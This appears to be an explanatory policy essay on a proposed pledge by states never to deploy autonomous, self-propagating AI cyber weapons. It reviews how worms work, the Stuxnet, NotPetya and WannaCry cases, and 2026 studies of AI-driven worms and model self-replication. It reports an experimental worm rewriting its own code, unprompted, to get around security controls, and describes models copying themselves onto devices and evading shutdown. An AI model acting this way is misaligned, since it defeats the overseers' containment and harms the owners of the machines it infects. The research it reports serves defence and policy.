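# State pledges not to deploy autonomous, self-propagating AI cyber weapons

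## What would a state be promising?

A state making this pledge would promise never to release AI-driven malware that spreads, picks its targets and adapts without human direction. Malware is software built to spy on, damage or take over computers against their owners' wishes, and both governments and criminals use it. The UN OEWG (2025), a working group on cyber security open to every UN member state, noted in its final report that a number of states are developing cyber capabilities for military purposes and that the use of these capabilities in conflicts between states is becoming more likely. The pledge would not restrict most of that activity. A state could still break into foreign networks, where the law allows, as long as people directed the work or the tools did not adapt.

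The ban would cover only malware that copies itself from machine to machine, selects its own targets, changes its method of attack in response to what it finds, and does all this without human direction. Human direction here means decisions a person makes after release about where the malware spreads and what it attacks. Instructions built in beforehand do not count, however detailed. An officer who approves a list of target networks on Monday and releases the malware on Tuesday has exercised judgment, but the malware operates without human direction from Tuesday on.

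### How a worm works

The pledge concerns worms in the strict sense, meaning malware that copies itself from one machine to another without a user's help. The *Worm* entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, reprints the US government's definition of a worm as a "self-replicating, self-propagating, self-contained program" that uses a network to spread. Some writers also include malware that needs a user's help. For example, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a GovAI study, counts the early email worms, which could not spread until somebody opened an attachment.

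A worm looks for another machine it can reach over the network. It gains access with an exploit, which is code or a technique that uses a flaw in software. It then copies itself onto the new machine and starts the copy running. The copy carries out the payload, the part of the malware that does the intended damage or spying. In ransomware the payload encrypts the victim's files, and in spyware it collects information and sends it out. Both machines then search for more machines to infect.

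A worm can do harm just by spreading, even if it carries no payload. Halstead and Righetti mention Sasser, a worm that caused damage only through the network traffic it created. A state therefore could not make a worm harmless just by leaving out a destructive payload, and the pledge as worded makes no exception for worms that only spy. Unless its makers build in a limit, a worm also spreads to every machine its exploit opens, including machines the attacker did not mean to reach. Stuxnet, built to damage Iranian centrifuges, and NotPetya, aimed at Ukraine, both caused this kind of collateral spread.

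An intrusion that operators steer lacks most of this. The operators work through command and control, which MITRE, a US nonprofit that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes as the set of techniques for communicating with compromised systems inside a victim's network. They use this channel to send instructions to malware after its release and, often, to receive results, which they read before deciding on the next step. This is slow, and each victim takes skilled labour. But a person can notice that the next machine belongs to a hospital, and the attacker can call the operation off. Defenders can also find the channel and cut it.

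A worm may have such a channel too. What matters for the pledge is whether anybody uses it to decide where the worm goes.

| Operation | Spreads by itself | Selects targets by itself | Adapts by itself | No human direction after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion steered by operators | No | No | No, the operators adapt | No |
| Conventional worm | Yes | Yes, by a fixed rule | No | Usually |
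| AI-driven worm that waits for a person to approve each target | Yes, once approved | No | Yes | No |
| AI-driven worm left to itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ban covers only the last row. The conventional worm falls outside it because of a single "No", which is odd, given that conventional worms did all the damage on record up to 2017. The case for drawing the line there must depend on what adaptation changes.

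### What an AI model adds

A conventional worm carries a fixed set of one or more exploits. Its makers choose them when they design the worm, and the attack fails when a target differs from what they assumed. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this "encoded logic". Because the set is fixed, defenders can stop the worm with patches, which are software updates that repair the flaws it uses. WannaCry spread in 2017, encrypting hundreds of thousands of systems within days, because so many owners had not installed a patch that had been available for months.

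In an AI-driven worm, an AI model chooses how to attack each machine the worm reaches. Guan and colleagues call this "generated logic". The model examines what the target is running, devises an attack, observes the result, and tries something else if the attack fails. If a patch closes one route, the model can look for another, such as a different flaw or a careless configuration. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) adds that such a worm could look for flaws in systems its makers knew nothing about, and could persist while defenders try to remove it.

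The worm still needs a weakness to exploit, and it cannot infect a machine it cannot reach; Guan and colleagues recommend wider use of network isolation. The larger change is in cost. Until now an attacker had to choose between expert teams, which can tailor an attack to a particular system but at great expense, and worms, which spread almost for free but only to machines with the right flaw. An AI-driven worm would tailor its attacks to particular systems and still spread widely at low cost.

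If the worm used a company's AI model over the internet, the company could notice and cut it off. The prototype that Guan and colleagues built and confined to an isolated test network instead used the computers it had infected to run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. No supplier could refuse it service, and shutting down any one machine would not stop the spread. This should worry the state that releases such a worm as much as the state that receives it, because there would be no central server to switch off, and the makers would need to have built in some other way to stop it.

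Several things that sound similar lie outside the pledge:

- A conventional worm that people wrote with an AI model's help. Halstead and Righetti study exactly this danger, and limit themselves to worms that cannot rework their own code after release. The UN working group's concern about "AI-generated malware" likewise attaches to how someone made the malware, and not to how it behaves once loose.
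- Worms that merely alter their own code. Halstead and Righetti class Conficker among these "polymorphic" worms. New code can carry the same old attack, and adaptation means a change of attack in response to the target.
- Self-replicating prompts, pieces of text that get AI email assistants to pass them on. Guan and colleagues treat these as a separate line of research.
- An AI agent that copies itself to other machines on its own initiative. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* separates this from deliberate deployment by people, and only deliberate deployment is something that a state can promise to forgo.

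### A pledge, a norm and a treaty

The state would be making a declaratory pledge, a public statement of what it will not do that binds it politically but not legally. The pledge would be unilateral, meaning that the state would not wait for others to promise the same. The United States made a pledge of this kind in April 2022, when Vice President Kamala Harris announced that it would no longer conduct destructive tests of missiles fired from the Earth's surface at satellites. The White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022) described this as the first such commitment by any nation and called on others to make similar ones so that it might become an international norm.

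A treaty, by contrast, is negotiated between states, each of which gives something up because the others do, and it binds them in law. It can also provide for inspections and set the terms on which a party may leave. For now, a treaty on cyber operations looks unattainable. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic 2026), a history of the UN talks of 2021 to 2025, describes how Russia proposed a draft convention with backing from Belarus, Cuba, North Korea and others. Several states, among them Canada, Germany and the United States, opposed any new treaty and argued that the real problem was poor compliance with existing commitments.

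Those commitments include 11 voluntary norms, which a group of government experts drew up in 2015 and the General Assembly then called on all member states to follow. One of them asks states not to knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. Like a declaratory pledge, the norms have no legal force, but they express what the international community expects of every state, including those that have made no statement on the subject. The UN OEWG reaffirmed that the norms do not seek to prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows, whereas a state acting alone can pledge to give up something it has a legal right to do.

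A state that pledges alone can also act at once. The working group needed consensus, and Kastelic reports that by the end of the talks states had agreed on none of the new norms before them, some of which dealt with AI. A smaller group can move faster by issuing a joint declaration, such as the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, whose text Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes. That declaration is not binding. Its recommended safeguards include the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour, and a worm with no point of control would be hard to reconcile with that recommendation. A joint text can go only as far as its most reluctant signatory will accept, so a state that wants stricter terms may prefer to pledge alone, though its pledge would bind no other state.

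A pledge that a state means as political can still bind it in law. The International Law Commission (2006), the UN's body of legal experts, adopted guiding principles on when a state's own declaration is legally binding. The declaration must be public, show that the state intends to be bound, and use clear and specific terms. It must also come from someone with the authority to commit the state, such as a head of government or foreign minister. France's 1974 statements that it would end nuclear tests in the atmosphere met these conditions. Other states may rely on a binding declaration and demand that the state respect it, and the state cannot revoke it arbitrarily. Whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends on the declaration's terms, how far others have relied on it and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. A government that wanted to keep its pledge political would have to choose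 its wording and its speaker carefully.

Even without legal force, the pledge would carry some weight. Puscas observes in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, that voluntary commitments create an expectation of compliance, and that states which dropped them met stern political reactions. Her strongest examples, though, are practices that states have followed for decades, such as reporting on nuclear activities, and a new pledge about worms would have no such history.

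### Use and development

A state would promise never to release autonomous, self-propagating AI cyber weapons. It could still research and build them, test them in a closed network, and keep finished weapons in reserve. The American pledge on anti-satellite missile tests is similarly limited. Panda and Silverstein (2022) point out in *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift* that its careful wording still permits tests against simulated targets in orbit, and so does not rule out developing the weapon.

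There are good reasons to limit the pledge to use and leave out development. Research on these weapons overlaps with research on defences against them. Guan and colleagues built their worm to study how to resist one, and a ban on development would prohibit a government laboratory from doing the same. Such a ban would also be nearly impossible to verify, because the work needs no test range or launch site.

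A pledge that covers only use leaves a gap, because exploits can escape from a state that never meant to share them. The exploits used in WannaCry and NotPetya came from the US National Security Agency. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked them in April 2017, and others used them in the two attacks that May and June. Such a pledge would not have prevented the leak. It also would not cover accidents, unless its wording treats an escape from a test network as a release.

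A pledge never to deploy these weapons would apply in war as well as in peace. It would also cover below-threshold operations, which are hostile acts too limited to count as a use of force or as part of an armed conflict. An advantage of naming a kind of weapon is that nobody has to settle whether an attack was grave enough before asking whether it broke the pledge.

### Definition, observation and attribution

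Three difficulties would keep other states from relying on this promise. The first is definition, and the other two depend on it. Some cases would be hard to classify. A worm that carries twenty exploits and a rule for choosing among them looks a little like one that adapts, and an operator who watches a thousand infections but never presses the stop button provides something a little like human direction. A ban has to define what it prohibits, but some confidence-building measures do not. Delegates at a workshop that Puscas describes remarked that the lack of an agreed definition of a space weapon had not prevented such measures in space. States can, for example, notify each other of launches without settling what a weapon is. Vagueness would also favour the state that made the promise, at least if the promise had legal force, because the International Law Commission requires any obligation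 whose scope is in doubt to be read narrowly.

A violation would also be hard to confirm after the fact. A missile that destroys a satellite leaves debris that other countries can track, but investigators who recover a worm's code from infected machines may still be unable to tell whether a person was choosing the targets. The pledge depends on whether humans made those decisions, and the absence of human decisions leaves little evidence. A state that had broken the pledge would be unlikely to report it, yet Puscas notes that multilateral work in the field depends on what states report about themselves, because national cyber capabilities and activities are so hard to monitor.

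Attribution is a technical, legal or political finding that a given actor carried out an operation. Panda and Silverstein call the use of anti-satellite missiles "immediately attributable", but a worm is harder to trace because it arrives from whichever machine it infected last. Its makers can also plant a false flag, evidence that makes the operation look like someone else's work. States disagree about what counts as proof and who should decide. Kastelic records that in the UN talks Russia insisted on "undisputable technical facts", some governments held that attribution was each state's sovereign decision, and others wanted an impartial international body to make it. Open-weight models make attribution harder still, because anyone can obtain the main component of an AI worm. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that even attackers with few resources may soon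 be able to deploy such worms. Finding one in the wild would therefore not by itself show that any state had broken a promise.

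## What went wrong with Stuxnet and NotPetya?

Evidence about what happens after a state releases a worm comes from conventional worms, mainly Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, and NotPetya, which struck in June 2017. Both infected machines far from the places their makers wanted to hit. Stuxnet did almost no damage to those machines, whereas NotPetya cost several American and European companies more than $100 million each.

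### Why Stuxnet had to work alone

Stuxnet targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas at high speed. Siemens controllers, small computers that run industrial machinery, governed the centrifuges. The plant was not connected to the internet, a separation engineers call an air gap. In The Irish Times' *Obama 'sped up' Iran cyberattacks*, a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, unnamed officials describe how the United States and Israel set out to cross the gap. The two countries relied on people who could enter the plant, some of them spies and others unaware of what their USB sticks carried.

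Operators cannot remotely steer an intrusion across an air gap. According to Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, an American security company's analysis of the code, engineers often program industrial controllers from Windows computers that never join an outside network. The attackers therefore built everything the sabotage needed into the worm. Stuxnet did have command and control. Copies that could get online reported back and could fetch new code, and infected machines on the same local network passed updates to one another. But no operator could look at the controller at the last step and decide whether to go ahead, so the makers had to decide before release.

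Stuxnet seems not to have spread by itself at first. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013), a specialist in the security of industrial controllers, traced an early version to a 2007 sample that looked like an ordinary project file for Siemens software. The attackers apparently added the code for spreading in a later version because they had lost physical contact with whoever carried the first one in. If Langner is right, a state that lost such human help today would have the strongest reasons to want an AI-driven worm.

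### From five companies to a hundred thousand machines

Between June 2009 and May 2010, the attackers infected computers at five organisations outside the plant, all with a presence in Iran. Every copy of Stuxnet kept a list of the machines it had passed through, so Symantec could use 3,280 samples to trace 12,000 infections back to ten starting points in these organisations. *Stuxnet* (2014), by the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, names the five. Most were industrial automation firms, and one was probably Kalaye Electric, the main manufacturer of Iran's centrifuges. Their staff had good reason to carry laptops and USB sticks into guarded plants.

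From there the worm copied itself through local networks, on USB sticks and in the project files that engineers exchange. It searched each computer for the Siemens software that programs controllers. If it found the software, it checked the controller's configuration and activated its sabotage payload only if that configuration matched the one its makers had specified.

The later version of Stuxnet that Langner analysed sped up the centrifuges at Natanz from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a standstill and then brought them back up to speed. Langner thinks the attackers wanted to wear out the machines and confuse the engineers, and chose not to destroy the plant in a single attack. The Irish Times reports that the last of a series of attacks in 2010 temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges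 then running. Officials estimated that Iran's nuclear programme was delayed by 18 months to two years, but some experts doubted this.

Stuxnet's makers had tried to limit collateral spread. The worm deleted itself from a USB stick once the stick had infected three computers. Each copy stopped infecting sticks after 21 days, and no copy would infect one after 24 June 2012. But other routes had different end dates, with one network exploit set to stop in June 2011 and another in January 2030.

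These limits slowed the worm but did not cap the total number of infections, because each newly infected computer could infect more USB sticks and other machines on its network. By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines. Their internet addresses were in more than 155 countries, and about 60 percent of the machines were in Iran.

Other counts differed. The percentages below come from eWEEK, a technology magazine, and the numbers of machines come from *Myrtus and Guava*, a September 2010 Kaspersky blog post. A dash means the source gives no figure.

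| Country | Share of early infections | Machines in the first five days of detection, July 2010 | Machines, 20–25 September 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | nearly 59% | 3,062 | 765 |
| Indonesia | 18.22% | 5,148 | 3,052 |
| India | 8.31% | 8,565 | 8,179 |
| Afghanistan | – | 533 | – |
| Azerbaijan | – | 454 | – |
| Kazakhstan | – | – | 1,340 |
| Russia | – | – | 1,138 |

Kaspersky could see only computers that ran its own products for home users, so a country where it had few customers appeared less infected than it was. Even the company's own July figures conflict. Kaspersky's *Myrtus and Guava, Episode 3* reported more than 5,000 cases in Iran within four days. The first numbers from ESET, another antivirus company, were further off. ESET's *Worm Win32/Stuxnet Targets Supervisory Systems in the U.S. and Iran* placed almost 58 percent of infections in the United States and 30 percent in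 Iran, but SecurityWeek reported that by September ESET's data showed Iran well ahead. Symantec's count deserves more weight because it came from traffic to the worm's command servers and did not depend on which antivirus program people had bought, though it missed every machine that could not get online.

### Two accounts of the escape

The officials blamed a programming error. In their account, the worm spread to an engineer's computer when it was connected to the centrifuges at Natanz. When the engineer later went online, the worm did not detect that it had left the plant. One official who briefed President Obama suspected that Israel had modified the code. David Sanger, who reported the story, says in WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012) that the worm "had started in Natanz and escaped".

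Langner considers it technically impossible for a laptop to have caught the worm from an infected controller, because the controller held only the payload and none of the code for spreading. Stuxnet moved between computers that shared a network or exchanged USB sticks, and did not search the internet for random victims. Contractors who worked at Natanz took their infected laptops to other clients. From there, the worm spread further through those clients' other contractors and through remote connections between company networks.

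The logs support Langner's account. Kaspersky traced the most prolific branch of the worm from Behpajooh, an automation firm in Isfahan that the attackers infected on 23 March 2010. A month later the worm had reached Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker, and by July it was in Russian and Belarusian companies. It could have spread this way without a bug at Natanz. The samples cover only part of the outbreak, so the worm may also have leaked separately from the plant, and Kaspersky still refers to "errors or design flaws". But the officials' version depends on a briefing by people who did not know who had introduced the error.

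The disagreement matters for a pledge because better testing might catch a bug, but on Langner's account a bug didn't cause the escape. Stuxnet got out through the same trusted connections it needed to get in, and a more carefully written worm that relied on contractors would also have escaped.

The attackers also could not recall the worm. According to members of his national security team, Obama asked after the escape, "Should we shut this thing down?" He decided to continue. Langner argues that they could not have shut it down. The worm contained no means of disabling the malicious code on infected controllers, which only the plant's engineers could have replaced. The attackers could at most have stopped injecting new attack routines. They lost even that ability in August 2010, when Iran's national telecommunications provider blocked traffic to the command servers to protect the country,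 cutting the last link through which anyone could have directed the worm.

Stuxnet still did little damage outside Iran. eWEEK reported that 15 Siemens customers had found the worm on their systems by 14 September 2010 and that none had reported harm. Owners had to clean their machines, but Langner worried more that others could copy the methods the worm had exposed.

### NotPetya had no such check

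*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes NotPetya as an attack on Ukraine by Russian military intelligence. The attackers planted a back door in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian firms used to file their taxes, and released the worm through it on 27 June 2017. Foreign companies with Ukrainian subsidiaries also used the program.

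Once inside a network, NotPetya spread automatically. It used EternalBlue, an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA), to enter computers that lacked the patch. It also carried Mimikatz, a tool that collects administrators' passwords from a computer's memory. It could use those passwords to enter patched computers too, so a company that had patched nearly all its machines could still lose most of them.

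NotPetya's payload encrypted the disk and displayed a ransom demand as a disguise. Paying could not recover the data because the attackers had not kept track of the decryption codes. Halstead and Righetti cite a Ukrainian official who said that NotPetya wiped a tenth of the country's computers and that half of those could not be recovered.

NotPetya had some limits. It entered through M.E.Doc, a program that mattered only in Ukraine, and it used EternalBlue to spread only within networks, not between them. About three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. The worldwide total may have been about 670,000, although that figure comes from one anonymous expert's estimate. But company networks cross borders. Maersk, the Danish shipping group, had M.E.Doc installed on a single computer in its Ukrainian operation, which was enough to halt its business worldwide.

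Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs over ten days. It nearly lost all its data, but one backup of a crucial server survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before the worm arrived. In a case study, Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2022) stresses the value of dividing a network into separate segments and having a sound recovery plan. The advertising group WPP suffered relatively little damage because it had never fully joined its systems together. The attackers controlled none of this, and the damage to each bystander depended on how it had arranged its network.

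Crosignani and colleagues collected the losses of eight listed companies from financial filings and press reports:

| Company | Business | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | Pharmaceuticals | $670 million |
| FedEx | Delivery, through its European subsidiary TNT Express | $400 million |
| Maersk | Shipping | $300 million |
| Mondelez | Food | $180 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | Consumer goods | $117 million |
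| Nuance | Dictation and transcription software | $92 million |
| Beiersdorf | Skin care | $43 million |
| WPP | Advertising | $15 million |

Some of the harm was more than financial. Merck could not fill orders for certain vaccines, and Nuance's transcription service for hospitals went down.

### Is $10 billion the right figure?

People commonly put NotPetya's total damage at $10 billion. The eight companies account for only $1.8 billion of that. If the $10 billion figure is right, most of the remaining damage fell on businesses that the worm never infected.

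Crosignani and colleagues looked for those businesses in a database of supply relationships and compared the victims' customers with similar firms. By a conservative estimate, the customers lost $7.3 billion, four times what the eight companies reported. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. The victims' suppliers showed no significant loss, and neither did firms one step further down the chain. The two sums total $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars, or about $12.4 billion today.

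Halstead and Righetti searched the academic literature and found no other estimate that set out its method. They think the total may be too high because some sales that one company lost may have gone to a rival or come a few months later, in which case society as a whole lost less than the customers did. They also think it may be too low because it leaves out governments, every Ukrainian company, and some large foreign victims. The law firm DLA Piper, for example, is missing because the supply data did not cover it. A rough correction for Ukraine raises the total to about $17 billion.

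Their second method gives a much lower estimate. Ukraine's finance minister said the attack cost 0.5 percent of the country's GDP. They divide that loss by the number of Ukrainian infections, adjust the cost per machine for incomes elsewhere, and get a worldwide total of $2.6 billion. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary". Halstead and Righetti settle on $3 billion to $10 billion and put more weight on the upper end, though their own corrected figure is well above that range. So $10 billion is about the right order of magnitude, and nobody has the data to be more exact.

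### WannaCry, the leak and the kill switch

WannaCry came six weeks before NotPetya, in May 2017, and used the same exploit, EternalBlue, which the NSA had used for espionage. After the Shadow Brokers leaked it in April, North Korea released a worm within a month and Russia within about two. Halstead and Righetti treat the leak as a natural experiment. Few groups can develop exploits of this quality, but for a short time everybody had one. The leak mainly helped other states. No lone hacker or small criminal gang is known to have built a major worm with EternalBlue, perhaps because patches closed the opportunity within about three months.

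WannaCry also had an off switch, which its makers may have left in by mistake. Before encrypting a machine, the worm tried to contact a gibberish web address and stopped if it received a response. About seven hours into the attack, when WannaCry had infected some 230,000 machines, a security researcher registered the address, which activated the switch. The security firm Kryptos Logic estimated that this prevented another 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. The switch failed where firewalls blocked the address, and the worm kept encrypting machines on those networks.

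A state could deliberately build such a switch into a worm, but anyone who found this one could use it, including defenders. A government that wanted its weapon to keep working would lock the switch so that only its own operators could use it, and victims would then have to wait for the attacker to stop the attack. Even a locked switch could not stop the worm on a machine that the signal never reached, as the Iranian block on Stuxnet's servers had already shown.

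Estimates of WannaCry's cost are less well supported than those of NotPetya's. Halstead and Righetti estimate about $1 billion by extrapolating from losses in England's National Health Service. They get an upper bound of $4 billion by assuming that each WannaCry infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection.

The same authors estimate that worse versions of the two worms could have cost about $100 billion. WannaCry might have had no kill switch, NotPetya might have spread between networks as well as within them, and either might have used a flaw for which no patch existed. Their methods give very different results:

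- WannaCry's infections doubled about every 1.2 hours. Eight more hours at that rate would have meant 24 million infected machines and $210 billion in damage. Twelve would have meant $2.2 trillion, which the authors reject as too high.
- A loss of 0.5 percent of GDP, as the minister claimed for Ukraine, would have come to $408 billion worldwide.
- Replacing 5 percent of the world's computers, the share that a Ukrainian official said NotPetya had destroyed in Ukraine, would have cost $25 billion, without counting lost business.
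- The insurance market Lloyd's, in scenarios of a global ransomware worm that arrives by email, put the damage at $85 billion to $193 billion.

The highest figures ignore what defenders do. Owners disconnect and patch machines as news spreads, and a company that has shut down after losing a tenth of its computers loses much less from the next tenth. After accounting for these effects, Halstead and Righetti estimate roughly $100 billion. Two of their four methods rely on Ukrainian officials' claims that they consider unreliable, and Lloyd's does not fully explain its calculations, so the number is best read as a sign that 2017 was far from the worst case. Security has improved since then, and for a worm released now, Halstead and Righetti use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion.

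### From conventional worms to AI

Stuxnet and NotPetya escaped in much the same way, through the ordinary connections between companies and the people who work for them. NotPetya became a disaster rather than a nuisance because its payload destroyed data on any machine it could infect, whereas Stuxnet's checked for one particular installation before it acted.

Such precise targeting is expensive. Langner concludes that Stuxnet's makers must have tested it on working centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, and The Irish Times reports that American laboratories built replicas of the Iranian machines for these tests. A state with less time or less intelligence about its target could not have written such a narrow check.

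Stuxnet gives a pledge about AI only partial support. Its makers took unusual care but still could not confine or recall the worm. Their care did keep bystanders from serious harm, which is the best historical argument against a complete ban. An AI-driven worm could carry the same kind of payload, with a fixed check for the target, and use the model only to get into each machine. This safeguard becomes weaker if the model also decides whether it has found the target, because testers can examine a fixed check before release and know what it will do on any controller, but they cannot be as confident in a model's judgment about unfamiliar systems.

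NotPetya is stronger evidence of the harm a reckless state can do to everyone else, but it did not need to adapt to be destructive. Taken alone, it supports a pledge never to release any destructive worm. The case for a pledge specific to AI has to rest on what limited the 2017 worms. WannaCry depended on unpatched machines, and Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 user whom the worm had infected. NotPetya got further inside networks because it had a second way to spread, using passwords. An AI-driven worm might find more ways to spread, different on each network.

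That is an inference from how the worms worked, since it was not tested in either case. Halstead and Righetti expect AI to help attackers avoid blunders like WannaCry's kill switch, but also to help software makers find and repair flaws before they sell a product. The events of 2017 cannot show which effect would be larger. The attackers' own mistakes and restrictions limited the damage that year, but a state that releases a more capable worm cannot count on similar mistakes to limit it again.

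## What can AI-driven worms do today?

The worms of 2017 could use only the attack methods their makers had built in. In June 2026, Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, published the first test of a worm that worked out its own attack methods.

The researchers released the worm in an isolated network built to resemble a company's, with 33 virtual machines (simulated computers) standing in for servers, office workstations and connected devices. Each machine had at least one weakness common in real companies. Some were published software flaws, including the one WannaCry and NotPetya used, and others were careless settings such as default passwords. The worm started on one machine and had no information about the others. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each time, without intervening.

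On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator access to 23.1 of the 33 machines and started a working copy of itself on 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. (The paper gives the share with administrator access as 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 percent.) Each copy then looked for further targets. A typical run produced five generations of copies, and two runs reached a seventh.

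Single attempts often failed. The worm found the right weakness in 82 percent of them but gained administrator access in only 44 percent. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, puts the success rate of a complete attack at about 37 percent. Repeated attempts made up for much of this, because when one copy failed to break into a machine, others tried different approaches. In two-thirds of the failed break-ins, the worm had chosen a suitable attack but written faulty code for it. Guan and colleagues expect that problem to shrink as models get better at programming.

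The best evidence that the worm can adapt is its success against careless settings. These differ from one machine to the next, so the worm had to devise an attack for each, whereas published flaws often come with public code that an attacker can reuse. Averaged over machines, the worm succeeded in 55 percent of attempts against careless settings and 52 percent against published flaws.

The model made so many errors when installing copies of the worm that the researchers wrote tools for the routine parts. With those tools, the worm started a copy on 88 percent of the machines it had broken into. The researchers also built the software that gave the model relevant information at each stage, and they credit this software more than the model for the result. A government programme could also build such tools and software, and would probably do it better.

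### Stolen computing power and new flaws

The worm's AI model fits on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models. When the worm takes over a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs a copy of the model. Copies of the worm on weaker machines send their queries to that machine, and switch to another if it goes offline. Because the model runs on victims' hardware, the attacker pays nothing for each new infection.

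The 15 main runs did not test whether the worm could spread using stolen computing power. To run several simulated networks at once on 30 GPUs, the researchers let every copy of the worm use a shared pool of the laboratory's own processors. They tested the theft of computing power separately, on machines with real GPUs attached. The worm installed its model and started a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 percent). The worm can therefore spread through a network and run on stolen GPUs, but no week-long run combined the two. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a worm starting with a single GPU might spread more slowly than theirs did.

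The researchers also set up three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The worm could read published information about these flaws while it ran, and it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the three machines, one document containing public instructions was enough.

This matters because most attackers rely on known flaws that owners have not yet repaired. Guan and colleagues think a worm with an up-to-date library could use a new flaw within hours of its publication. The worm would still need a steady supply of new documents for that library, which the researchers provided in the test.

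### An easy network and a slow worm

The test network was much easier to attack than a real one. Every machine was vulnerable and could be reached from every other, and the researchers installed no antivirus software, active firewall or monitoring. The experiment therefore measured how well the worm could attack weak machines, but not how well it could find a few weak machines among many strong ones or how long it would last once defenders noticed it. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and its model dated from 2025 and was not among the best even then.

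The worm was also slow. It needed about five days to reach half the network, because each target took hundreds of queries to the model. WannaCry's infections doubled about every 1.2 hours. Defenders would have days to respond to a worm like this one, although faster chips and more efficient models will shorten that time.

On several occasions the worm rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, sometimes to get around security controls on the machine. Nobody had instructed it to improve itself. This result was less expected, and it bears directly on whether a state could control such a weapon. The researchers had assumed the worm could tamper with any safeguard within its reach, so they placed every containment measure outside the simulated machines.

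A state that released an AI-driven worm on the internet would have to put any stop date or list of forbidden targets inside the worm, where the worm might alter it. Stuxnet's makers could rely on their stop dates staying as written.

### Other tests of self-copying

Earlier researchers mostly studied whether AI could copy itself, without asking it to break into anything. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that covered obtaining resources, getting a model's files out of a company's control, installing the model on new computers and keeping it running there. The five leading models of the time managed many of these steps, but the institute judged that none posed a credible threat. Newer models have since surpassed them.

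In 2024 and 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI systems could carry out the whole process of copying themselves. In the later study, 11 of 32 systems did so without human help. But a system that copies itself to a computer it already controls has not done the hardest part of what a worm does, which is to break into a variety of machines. Guan and colleagues make this criticism of the whole line of research.

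Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, tested whether AI agents could break into other computers and copy themselves there. According to Live in the Future, a website that covered the May 2026 study, the success rate had risen from 6 to 81 percent within a year, with an Anthropic model achieving the higher figure. The conditions favoured the attacker. Each target ran a web application with a flaw that a competent administrator would have patched, and had a GPU able to run the model. The agents were instructed to copy themselves, and no person reviewed their commands. An agent in the real world would first have to find such machines. Even so, the steep rise suggests that breaking in and copying are becoming routine for leading models when somebody supplies the targets.

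### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

The Toronto worm ran its model on expensive processors, which most homes and many offices do not have. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether small models could self-replicate on cheap equipment. They count a model as small if it has at most 30 billion parameters, the numbers that make up an AI model. The largest models may have trillions.

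Researchers first tested whether AI could get a model running on an unfamiliar device. A model with 9 billion parameters managed this on eight of nine types of hardware. Conventional malware needs a version written for each kind of device, so a worm with this skill could spread to equipment its makers had never considered. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that small models succeeded at the set-up task 45 percent of the time in the first generation, and that the rate rose to as much as 84 percent when they left notes for later copies.

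Zhou and Freeman also split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. The model worked, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, or roughly a word every three or four seconds. *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that a model running at this speed would need 71 to 150 hours, or three to six days, to set up one new installation. This is in line with Zhou and Freeman's estimate that infections would double every few days.

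Two million such devices would together have about as much computing power as 40 data-centre GPUs, so a worm of this kind would be a poor way to steal computing power. But it would be hard to remove, because people would have to clean or unplug a great many neglected devices.

The most ambitious test used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. The AI had to find the other machines, copy files to them, get a model running on each and continue from there. Among the open-weight models, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that it reached seven in the other trial.

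This test is weaker evidence than it first appears, for two reasons. First, the imitation devices had an open connection that required no login, so the AI did not need to break in. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) notes that Zhou and Freeman therefore treat the result as an upper limit on real-world success. Second, GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. The devices were too small to run it, so it directed the operation from a separate server and installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters, on them.

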